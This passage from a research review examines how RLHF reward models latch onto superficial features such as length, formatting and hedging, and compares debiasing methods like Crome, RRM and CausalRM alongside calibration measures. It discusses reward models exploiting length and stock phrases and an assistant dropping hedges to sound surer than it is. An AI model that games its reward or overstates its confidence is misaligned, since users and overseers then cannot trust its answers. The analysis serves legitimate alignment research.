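There is some evidence that the subtraction helps. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with results ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. A fixed penalty of 0.001 reward points per character raised accuracy by an average of 2.18 points. So for most of these models, length was misleading more often than it was informative on this set of responses. The method takes 30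 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses, and it also works for other measurable features, such as formatting. A developer can therefore decide that almost any countable feature should not matter and apply that decision without collecting new judgements.

### Rewriting responses and labelling the pairs

If comparing different responses makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of content, an obvious remedy is to have a language model rewrite a response to create a counterfactual pair. No annotator has seen the rewritten version, so the designer has to decide which of the two is better.

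A designer who thinks the feature is superficial can label the pair a tie. The usual loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible choices. If d is the gap between the scores,

tie loss = −½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)].

With a gap of 0 between the two scores, both probabilities are one half and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. With a gap of 1, the model gives one version a probability of 0.731 and the other 0.269, so the two losses are 0.313 and 1.313, which average 0.813. With a gap of 2, the average loss is 1.127. The average is the same whichever version scores higher, and it is lowest at a gap of 0, so training on ties moves the two scores together.

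A tie label has exactly the same effect as a record showing that annotators split evenly. In the earlier hypothetical pair of two-fact answers, one padded to 80 words, 73% of annotators chose the longer one. Their choices alone would give the padded answer a lead of 1.0. If the designer adds one tie label for every human choice, the training data implies that about 61.5% prefer the padded answer, and the best-fitting lead falls to 0.47. With nine tie labels for every human choice, it falls to 0.09. The annotators' choices are the same in each case, so the number of synthetic labels the designer adds determines how far the lead falls.

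Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, train the reward model against some of its preferences for longer responses. Suppose it prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. They produce several versions of A that keep its meaning but change its length, for example by cutting filler and repetition, and do the same for B. If more than half of the new comparisons reverse the reward model's ranking, they conclude that length caused the original preference. They then add a training pair in which B is preferred to the version of A that matches B's length. They also add pairs in which a response is preferred to a version of the same length with worse content.

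A reversal is good evidence that the score depends on length, but it doesn't show whether it should. Kim and colleagues assume that when two responses are about equally long, any remaining preference reflects the quality of their content. They therefore treat the reward model's choice at equal length as the correct label, and infer that A itself was worse than B. The correction thus comes from the reward model they suspect of bias, and no annotator compares the new versions.

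The judgement also depends on what counts as the same content. Kim and colleagues define it as the same meaning despite differences in tone, redundancy or structure, and use a classifier to check each rewrite. By that definition, the plain and polite versions of the painkiller answer have the same content. The deferential version is harder to classify because "this is your call" could be a difference in tone or a different recommendation, and the classifier has to treat it as one or the other. Length is easier to check because they divide responses into five bins by token count.

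Kim and colleagues report that their reward model relied less on length and that the language model trained with it wrote more concisely. Both results would be expected if the labels worked as intended, but they would look much the same if some of the deleted words had been useful.

### Asking a language model what quality consists of

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, identifies what makes a response good and leaves the superficial features unnamed. In its causal graph, only the question and a few quality attributes have arrows leading to the true reward. If the graph is right, nobody needs to list the superficial features, however many there are.

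The input is about 60,000 preference pairs. For each pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads the question and both answers and names five attributes that matter, with weights that add up to one. It then rewrites the losing answer to improve one attribute at a time and the winning answer to worsen one at a time, with instructions to change nothing else. The better version in each resulting pair is labelled the winner. Gemini also checks the rewrites, and a filter keeps the pairs that are difficult for an ordinary reward model or that it ranks wrongly.

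Srivastava and colleagues also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them ties. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the researchers reason that only superficial features could explain a preference between them. The final training set is about three and a half times the size of the original.

In one example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Gemini, the language model making the judgement, gives accuracy a weight of 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1. To damage accuracy, it replaces the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat with a claim that they make the sky brighter. To damage conciseness, it adds repetition and chatty phrases.

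This list of quality attributes includes format and conciseness, although the causal graph gives formatting and length as examples of superficial ones. Gemini's choice is reasonable, since the user asked for a table. But it means that a feature can count as superficial for one question and not for another, and that a language model decides when it does.

Nobody has to list the superficial features for Crome, but listing the features that count still affects everything left off. If Gemini omits warmth from its five attributes for a frightened patient's question, Crome will produce no pair in which the warmer answer wins for being warm. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the error in learning what matters grows only slowly with the number of superficial features. The proof assumes that changing a quality attribute does not change the superficial ones. Elsewhere they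 acknowledge that length can change along with clarity, which is one reason they added the ties.

Those ties also do not show the reward model which features to ignore. When an answer about painkillers is paired with a question about bicycle repair, its accuracy is as useless as its politeness, so the tie does not distinguish between them. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties should teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A model could learn that perfectly and still give extra credit for bullet points in every relevant answer. The training data also contains the original preferences, including any preference for bullet points. Crome may well reduce a reward model's reliance on style, but its training objective does not require the strict invariance defined earlier.

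An alternative version of the method requires something closer to a judgement that a feature does not matter. A language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winning answer's content while keeping the losing answer's style, and the pair is labelled a tie. The model compares the two under an instruction that makes tone irrelevant whatever the question: "Focus only on what is said, not how it's said." This version did best on a test with reworded and otherwise altered text, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

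Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly. The gain was largest on safety questions, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.0%. A small fall like this would be expected if the reward model had stopped using something that swayed the original judges, but it is unclear from these figures whether the judges were wrong to be swayed.

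The global warming example also gives a reason to doubt the assumption that the link from quality attributes to reward would stay the same with a different labeller. Suppose the detailed painkiller answer gains one unit of completeness and loses one unit of conciseness. Gemini's weights are 0.25 for completeness and 0.10 for conciseness, so the reward rises by 0.15. For a reader who swapped these weights, the reward would fall by 0.15 for the same changes in the answer.

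Calling one of them mistaken would assume the independent standard of quality that people disagree about.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried a different language model, Gemma-3-27B, for naming attributes and rewriting answers. RewardBench accuracy was 85.2%, above the ordinary reward model's. This is reassuring about the choice of language model, but the preference data was the same, so the test gives little evidence about what would happen with preferences from different people.

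### Checking which prompt an answer was written for

RRM, which stands for robust reward model, uses a rule that needs no rewriting and no list of attributes. Liu and colleagues divide whatever influences a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt, and artifacts, which depend on the responses alone. They then mix up the preference data so that prompts appear alongside answers to other prompts, and label the results as follows:

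- If both answers were written for the prompt, the annotator's original choice stands.
- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

The rule can produce 14 extra examples from each original one. After discarding easy examples, Liu and colleagues had 2.4 million examples, up from 700,000. Responses that were preferred for their own prompts now also appear as rejected responses for other prompts, which makes the features of the preferred and rejected groups more alike. In the original data, the preferred response was longer about 60% of the time, and in the new data the lengths were much more balanced.

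RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding, which could explain why reasoning didn't improve but hardly explains why it got worse. They also added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers, and found that RRM picked answers with that opening less often than the ordinary reward model did. Removing the ties and training again barely changed the results, so most of the effect seems to come from making on-topic answers win.

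The judgement that a feature does not matter is built into the definition of an artifact as a feature that does not depend on the prompt. "I hope that helps" would fit almost any prompt, so it counts as an artifact, as people who worry about politeness would want. But whether a statement about a medicine is true does not depend on the prompt either. Read literally, the definition makes the truth of an answer's statements an artifact and counts only their relevance as quality. Truth can still influence the reward model because the annotators' original choices remain in the data.

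RRM treats deference as contextual signal, because a sentence like "You have taken the two together before" makes sense only as a reply to a particular user. Sycophancy also usually depends on an opinion in the prompt, so pairing answers with the wrong prompts gives the reward model little reason to ignore it. RRM is better suited to removing stock phrases like "Sure, here is the response:" than to removing flattery.

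### Letting the preference data draw the line

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid specifying features in advance, because nobody can anticipate everything a language model might exploit. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes their method, CausalRM. The language model at the core of the reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers. CausalRM learns to compress these into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and computes the score from the causal part alone.

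During training, the causal part has to predict which response annotators preferred, and a penalty limits any information it keeps beyond what that prediction requires. A second predictor estimates the preference from the non-causal part, and training adjusts that part to make the estimate fail. Together, the two parts must also reconstruct the original numbers, which stops the system from simply discarding information.

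The input is the same preference data as for an ordinary reward model, and no person or language model names the features to ignore. In practice, the annotators' choices decide, because the causal part is meant to hold the information that helps predict those choices, and the other part holds the rest. If annotators consistently like flattery, it predicts their choices well, so the training objective favours treating it as causal. "Causal" here means something like "useful for predicting preferences, in compressed form". This is compatible with the view that quality is whatever annotators prefer, but it does not help a designer who thinks the annotators are mistaken.

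In the reported results, accuracy on held-out dialogue preferences was 72.3%, against 70.6% for an ordinary reward model, and accuracy on dialogue from other datasets was 62.3%, against 59.7%. On mathematics, the average score hardly varied with the length of the solution, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores.

To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of each kind in the test data. CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, while the ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. The phrase expresses willingness to answer, not agreement with an opinion, so the experiment tests resistance to a stock opening. That resistance is useful, but a reward model could pass the test and still favour answers that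 tell users they are right.

The result is also slightly puzzling, because a phrase that goes with the preferred response 80% of the time is a very good predictor. If the preference labels alone determined the division, CausalRM should have learned to use it. The compression penalties probably explain much of the difference. Removing them lowered accuracy on this test by 24.6 points, whereas replacing the two-part design with a single compressed part lowered it by only 3.8. Yang and colleagues set the strength of the compression, so they have some influence over which features remain, though it would be hard to predict which ones.

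### Tests that share the verdict

Developers choose among these methods by their test results, so whoever designs the test influences what reward models ignore. Liu and colleagues trained the same language model with three reward models and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's. They reported both the raw win rate and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

| Reward model | Average length in characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
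|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

ODIN produced a worse language model than ordinary training by the plain win rate, but a much better one by the length-controlled win rate. Both win rates are based on the same answers and differ only in how they treat length. Neither is neutral, because AI judges tend to favour long answers, and the correction removes any real benefit of length along with that tendency. RRM beats the ordinary reward model on both measures, so the case for it doesn't depend on whether length matters.

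Dubois and colleagues found that correcting an AI judge's scores for length made them match Chatbot Arena's human votes more closely, which gives the correction some independent support. Those votes were not corrected for length, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured length more than people did, not that people were indifferent to it. Chatbot Arena later controlled its own votes for length and formatting. Agreement with the human votes could not be used to check that correction, because it adjusted the votes themselves.

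Some researchers build this judgement into their tests by telling the judge which features to discount. Srivastava and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers chosen by Crome with answers chosen by other reward models. They told it to concentrate on the core information rather than style, formatting, length or politeness, unless these directly affected how clear or useful the content was. When each reward model picked from 32 candidate answers, Crome's choice won 44.8% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's choice and lost 21.9%. This is strong evidence that Crome picks better answers by this standard, but a reader who values politeness for its own sake would want to see the comparison repeated without the instruction.

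Yang and colleagues asked their judge, the language model Qwen3-Max, to predict which response most people would prefer, and gave it no advice about style. On prompts like those in training, language models trained with CausalRM won 54.8% of comparisons with those trained on an ordinary reward model, and lost 12.1%. An AI judge may be wrong about what people prefer, but these instructions at least left open whether style matters.

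Building a robustness benchmark involves a similar decision about which edits should leave a ranking unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt one called reWordBench, whose edits include typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation, irrelevant additions and paraphrases. Crome ranked 72.7% of the altered pairs correctly, against 60.0% for the ordinary reward model. It is hard to defend a reward model whose ranking changes because of a few spaces. Ignoring paraphrases is harder to justify, and Srivastava and colleagues themselves warn that rewording an answer can accidentally change its content. A paraphrase of the painkiller answer, for example, could easily drop "can" and "some".

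The table below lists who decides in each case. The last column gives the basis for treating a feature as superficial, not evidence that the method removes it.

| Method or test | Who decides | What evidence they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty across bins (Wang and colleagues) | The researchers who name the feature | A measurement of the feature in each response |
| Separate length score (ODIN) | The researchers, who chose length | The length of each response |
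| Calibration after training (Huang and colleagues) | The researchers, who assume that quality does not vary with length | The reward model's average score at each length |
| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | The researchers, who define "same content", and a classifier that applies the definition | Reversals in the reward model's own rankings |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model that names five quality attributes | The question and two answers |
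| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | A rule that the researchers wrote | A record of which prompt each answer was written for |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | Annotators, through their choices, and the researchers who set the compression | Existing preference data |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | The benchmark's designers | Agreement with human votes in Chatbot Arena |
| reWordBench | The benchmark's designers | A judgement that each edit preserves meaning |

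## Length, detail and formatting

Methods that remove the effect of length on reward usually measure length by counting words, characters or tokens. But people who complain that an answer is too long or too thin are rarely objecting to the count. "Length" can also mean the amount of information, explanation suited to the reader, or padding. These often increase along with the word count, so two people can argue about whether length matters while meaning different things by it.

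### Four meanings of "length"

In the painkiller example, the detailed version adds information as well as words, unlike the padded version. Suppose another version explains that the painkiller can make the body retain salt and water, which raises blood pressure. A pharmacist already knows this and would consider the sentence padding, but a patient who feels fine may need a reason to take the advice seriously. The same sentence can be explanation or padding depending on the reader, so a reward model can't distinguish the two by counting words or facts.

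The prompt matters too. The user might add "answer in one sentence" or "explain it fully, I want to understand".

| What increases | The question as asked | "Answer in one sentence" | "Explain it fully" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | No value in itself | More words may break the instruction | No value in itself, though a full answer needs more of them |
| Information (the kidney warning) | Useful to some readers | May be worth including, but competes for space | Part of what the user asked for |
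| Explanation (salt and water) | Helps a patient, not a pharmacist | Probably has to go | The main thing the user asked for |
| Padding | Costs a few seconds | Wastes the only sentence | Still adds nothing |

When the user sets a word limit, length is relevant to quality. An answer can't grow from 20 words to 60 and still obey a 30-word limit, so the counterfactual pair that the definition needs doesn't exist, even if obeying the limit is counted as a separate feature.

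Experiments with AI judges show that information and word count can have different effects. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge. Tripling an answer's length by repeating it added no information, and the longer version won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Asking for detailed answers raised both information and win rate, while asking for brief ones lowered both. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Unpredictable text isn't always useful, so the measure doesn't distinguish the kidney warning from an equally surprising fact that nobody needs.

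In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested separately how five AI judges from 2024 and 2025 responded to padding and to missing information. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge was supposed to call a tie. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other cut short. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so a judge can prefer complete answers without favouring padded ones.

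Padding is easiest to measure when everybody agrees that a short answer is enough. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts such as "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" and wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each ("Jupiter"). They counted how many extra characters each of 76 language models produced. When reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient, the researchers rewrote or dropped the prompt. This makes the count of padding credible, but it excludes questions like the painkiller question, where people disagree about what the reader needs. The researchers acknowledge that there is no gold standard for length.

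### Rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared how reward models and people respond to five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to increase one feature, and then rewrote the result to reduce that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that both versions would carry any side effects of rewriting. For length, they told GPT-4o to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else.

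They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority choice. They also scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same collection of 80,000 preference pairs, and reported two measures:

- skew = the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature
- miscalibration = the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's

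"Miscalibration" here means disagreement with people, not a mismatch between an answer's confidence and its accuracy. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on individual pairs. If both prefer the longer version in six of the same ten pairs, their skews are identical, but they could disagree on as many as eight pairs because the six may not be the same ones.

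The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of the length pairs, while the human majority preferred it in only 33.7%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each feature with preferences. For length, the correlation was about −0.09 with human choices and about 0.67 with a reward model's. The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. When every pair has one longer and one shorter version, a skew of 60.1% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2, so length alone probably doesn't explain all of the 0.67.

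Why the reward models prefer longer responses is also unclear. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models exaggerate slight imbalances in their training data. But in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the preferred response was the longer one in 44.6% and the shorter one in 51.6%. Exaggerating that imbalance would, if anything, lead to a preference for shorter responses. The preference for length may have come from the language models that the reward models were built from, or from something that accompanies length in the data.

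To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which both responses lacked the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They then trained each reward model to score the original chosen response higher than this new version. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
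| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Retraining worked well for jargon and vagueness and barely changed the average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. For length, it made the models favour longer answers less often but hardly improved their agreement with people. If every changed choice went from the longer answer to the shorter one, about nine choices in every 100 pairs moved towards the human majority and six moved away from it.

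In all these figures, the "correct" answer is the majority vote of three annotators, which is a weak standard for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority. Their formula counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so agreement can't fall below 66.7%, and the annotators were unanimous on only about 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous on about a quarter of pairs, or fewer if they sometimes called a tie. The overall preference for shorter versions is probably real, since the majority chose them about twice as often as longer ones. But on any single pair, three other annotators might easily have given a different "correct" answer.

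The three annotators for vagueness were authors of the paper, because the questions needed technical knowledge. They agreed much more often, but they had also chosen vagueness as a fault to study.

### Ordinary conversations

The evidence on length is very different in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people from many countries talked to language models and rated the responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 responses that 21 models wrote to 1,396 participants. Each participant's opening prompt went to as many as four models at once, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one, where it appeared on the screen and 11 other features of the text, such as relevance and refusals.

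An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher, the largest association of any measured feature. The typical gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was 52 points, so length accounts for a modest part of it. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the association was only 1.84 points.

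Participants also rated their chosen answer on several qualities. They tended to find it more "factual and informative" when it was longer than its rivals. The survey item combines two qualities, and a longer answer may really be more informative, so this result does not show that length fools people into believing things. The density of numbers and names in an answer had almost no association with the "factual and informative" rating, but density is a crude measure of information. Chen and colleagues did not have anyone check whether the answers were true.

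Before their conversations, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. The relative order of these priorities didn't predict how much credit they gave responses for length. But participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments after the conversations gave less credit for length, and those who asked for longer answers gave more, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. The researchers' coding rules detected a request for a shorter answer from 7% of participants and for a longer or more detailed one from 24%. The true shares are probably higher, because the rules missed most of the requests that a human coder found.

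People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one participant in eleven would mark longer answers down. Nobody could reliably identify those participants from this data, because most people had only about six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weight from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated. A model that predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher was right 65.8% of the time. Adding personal information improved its accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of participants in general improved it by 1.11 points.

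A reward model with one fixed weight for length will be wrong for some users. Asking them how long they like their answers looks more promising than asking about their values or watching a handful of conversations, neither of which can solve the problem.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most human raters preferred the shorter answer in two thirds of the rewritten pairs, while PRISM participants rated longer answers higher. Both results can be right because the extra words had different sources.

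In ordinary responses, a longer answer usually says more. Kim and colleagues explain that they rewrite responses because changing the length of a natural response tends to change its content too, so people would rarely see two versions that differ only in length. The answers that PRISM participants compared may have differed in facts, examples and care as well as length. The median answer was also only 57 words long, and an extra sentence is more likely to help an answer of that length than a 400-word one. A cap on the models' output cut off about one answer in eight mid-sentence.

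The annotators of the rewritten pairs saw text that GPT-4o had been told to lengthen without adding content. They disliked it, which is good evidence that people don't value length for its own sake. But the rewrites changed more than length. In a sample pair, the base answer says that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and a fall in cortisol, all in one laborious sentence. A reader who rejected it might have objected to the extra information, the jargon or the worse prose.

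Rewriting an answer to make it longer can show how people react to that way of lengthening it, but not whether they would like a longer answer from a writer with more to say. PRISM can show what accompanies high ratings in real use, but it doesn't test whether people would rate an answer lower if it were shortened without losing any facts. Together, the two studies suggest that people like what often comes with length more than length itself, but neither establishes how much weight a reward model should give to length.

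### Lists, headings and bold text

Designers often class formatting as superficial too, but people and reward models agreed more closely on it. In the rewritten pairs, the reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often. Miscalibration was 12.6%, the lowest for any feature. Retraining the models to dislike lists raised it to 17.3%, though a change of that size could be chance. Chen and colleagues found that lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher and with answers that participants found more helpful.

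Soumik reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the judges were biased and that formatting did not make the answers more readable. Thirty pairs are too few to establish this. If one annotator chose markdown in 17 of 30 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

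Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the formatting affected the reader. In the painkiller answer, putting "Check with a pharmacist first" on its own line could help a hurried reader find the one thing to do. Splitting the rest into bullet points might separate the advice from the reason for it. Counting lists and headings does not distinguish between these two effects.

### Whether a reward model should ignore length

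One argument for ignoring length is that longer answers make readers more confident without making them better judges. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people a language model's answers to quiz and exam questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with none. Longer explanations made people more confident. But given one correct and one incorrect answer, a participant would be more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none. Chance is 50%, and the difference between the two conditions was too small to mean much.

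It is fair to object that most of these participants lacked the knowledge to check an explanation, and that people read explanations for other reasons, such as to learn how something works. These objections defend explanations, but they give no reason to reward word count. Many ordinary users are also in the participants' position, since people often ask about things they can't check. If annotators are too, some of their preference for longer answers comes from misplaced confidence, and a reward model will learn that preference.

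Another argument is that a reward model can give credit for useful facts directly, so it doesn't need length as a clue. That depends on how well it recognises useful facts. *One Bias After Another* describes an attempt to cancel the length bias of five reward models on school mathematics. One model's accuracy rose from 56% to 76% on pairs where the correct solution was verbose, and stayed at about 81% where it was concise. The only model that had favoured verbose solutions fell from 84% to 47% where the correct solution was verbose, and did not improve where it was concise. That model seems to have had little ability to judge solutions except by their length. Correcting for length helps a reward model that can judge content, but doesn't give that ability to a model that lacks it.

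Borisov and colleagues add that unnecessary words waste reading time, money and energy. These are reasons to penalize length slightly rather than ignore it, but the penalty would have to be small enough that adding a useful warning still raised a response's score.

However, users rate longer answers higher, and a designer who removes that preference is overruling them. The usual reply is that users are rewarding the information in longer answers, which the designer intends to keep rewarding. The rewritten pairs support this reply, as does the difference between padding and truncation in Soumik's experiment. But a designer who makes this reply has to show that the reward model still gives credit for the information after training, which a drop in average length doesn't show.

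Another objection to ignoring length is that the right length varies with the request and the reader, as the PRISM participants' comments illustrate. A reward model that ignored length would not favor shorter answers for users who want brevity or longer ones for users who want detail. A designer could make an exception for prompts that mention length, such as "answer in one sentence", but this would not help the many users who have a preference and never mention it.

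The hardest cases arise when a designer counts useful content as part of length. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed comparisons in which clinicians chose between two AI answers to a medical question and rated each for harmlessness and accuracy. The preferred answers tended to be longer. In 5,168 comparisons, a group of features that the researchers call "surface" predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than the harmlessness and accuracy ratings did. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, and stress that the preferred answer was rated no safer than the other in 46% of comparisons. But it was rated less safe in only 4%, so in most of that 46% the answers tied on safety and the clinicians had to choose on other grounds.

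The "surface" group consists of length, clarity and completeness. This classification makes the warning about kidney disease a surface feature of the painkiller answer. Every sentence of the plain version, which omits the warning, is accurate, but a patient with kidney disease who reads it won't learn that their risk is higher. A designer who trains a reward model to ignore length should therefore treat completeness as a separate feature that affects quality, and test whether adding such a warning still raises the score.

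## Hedging and expressed confidence

A hedge is usually only a word or two, but unlike padding, it can change what an answer claims. In the painkiller answer, "can" and "some" keep the claims true, while "I think" would add unjustified doubt. So whether a hedge affects an answer's quality depends on the hedge's purpose and on whether the answer is right.

### Three uses of a hedge

An assistant answering the painkiller question could hedge for different reasons. "It weakens only some blood pressure tablets, and I don't know whether yours are among them" expresses uncertainty. "You might want to check with a pharmacist" politely softens an instruction, though the assistant has no doubt that the user should check. "I am not a doctor and this is not medical advice" protects the assistant, or the company that runs it, from blame.

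Asking what would make each hedge unnecessary helps to tell them apart. Once the user names the tablets, the assistant can say whether the painkiller weakens them and drop the statement of uncertainty. If the user asks for a blunt answer, the courtesy is unnecessary. The protective caveat would stay whatever the user said, because it doesn't depend on the answer.

A designer could reasonably train a reward model to ignore courtesy hedges, if readers recognise them as courtesy, and might penalise protective caveats for wasting the reader's time. Neither treatment suits a hedge that expresses real uncertainty, but the wording is often the same. "I think you should ask a pharmacist" could express doubt or tact. Measures of hedging tend not to separate these uses. For example, *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge to count "opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty,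 or caveats" as hedging.

### Confidence and the chance of being right

Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, not how likely it is to be right. An answer with no hedge sounds confident even if it doesn't claim certainty, so deleting a hedge makes an answer sound surer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, then asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, but chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with a hedge.

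The Brier score measures how well stated confidence matches the facts. For each answer, take the stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The average over many answers is the score, and lower is better. Suppose a source is right 60% of the time but always says it is 90% sure. Its score is

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.

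If the source said 60% instead, its score would be 0.24, although its answers would be no more accurate. Squaring the error is essential because, if the score were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the source would average 0.48 by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%. Lower is better, so it would do best by claiming certainty.

Calibration alone does not make a source useful, as a third source with the same accuracy shows.

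| Source (each right 60% of the time) | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.33 |
| Always says 60% | 0.24 |
| Says 90% on half its answers and 30% on the other half, and is right that often in each half | 0.15 |

The source that always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its listeners cannot tell which answers to check. The last source gets the best score because its confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones.

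Leading AI systems vary widely on this measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and told them to state a probability with each answer. The best Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration, was 0.103 and the worst was 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a system would get by guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25%.

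### Why a reward model should not ignore confidence

An answer with a 60% chance of being right could be given with a stated confidence of 90% or 60%. A reward model that is invariant to stated confidence has to give both versions the same reward, even though the first has a worse expected Brier score (0.33 versus 0.24, where lower is better). Training then does nothing to make the assistant honest about its doubts, and other pressures can push its stated confidence up. For instance, a length penalty may discourage hedges because they add words.

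A fixed bonus or penalty for confidence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, because readers act on confident wording, it adds one point to the value of a right answer and takes one point from a wrong answer. If half the answers are right, confidence has an average effect of zero. A designer who looked only at averages would call it superficial, and it would meet the formal definition of a spurious feature as long as correctness was missing from the list of features. With correctness on the list, confidence matters for every answer. A reward model needs to track how confidence and correctness go together, which it can't do if it is required to treat all levels of confidence alike.

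*One Bias After Another* proposes a ranking that depends on correctness. From best to worst, it runs:

1. a correct answer stated directly
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. an incorrect answer with a hedge
4. an incorrect answer stated directly

The proposal allows ties, so a reward model that ignored hedges and scored correct answers above incorrect ones would satisfy it. But ties give the assistant no reason to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. The score differences between direct and hedged answers also need to be the right size. If directness gains one point when the answer is right and loses one when it is wrong, an assistant maximises its reward by dropping the hedge whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If directness loses nine points when the answer is wrong, the threshold rises to 90%. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and a penalty that suits a pub quiz would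 be dangerously low for questions about medicines.

### What annotators and reward models favour

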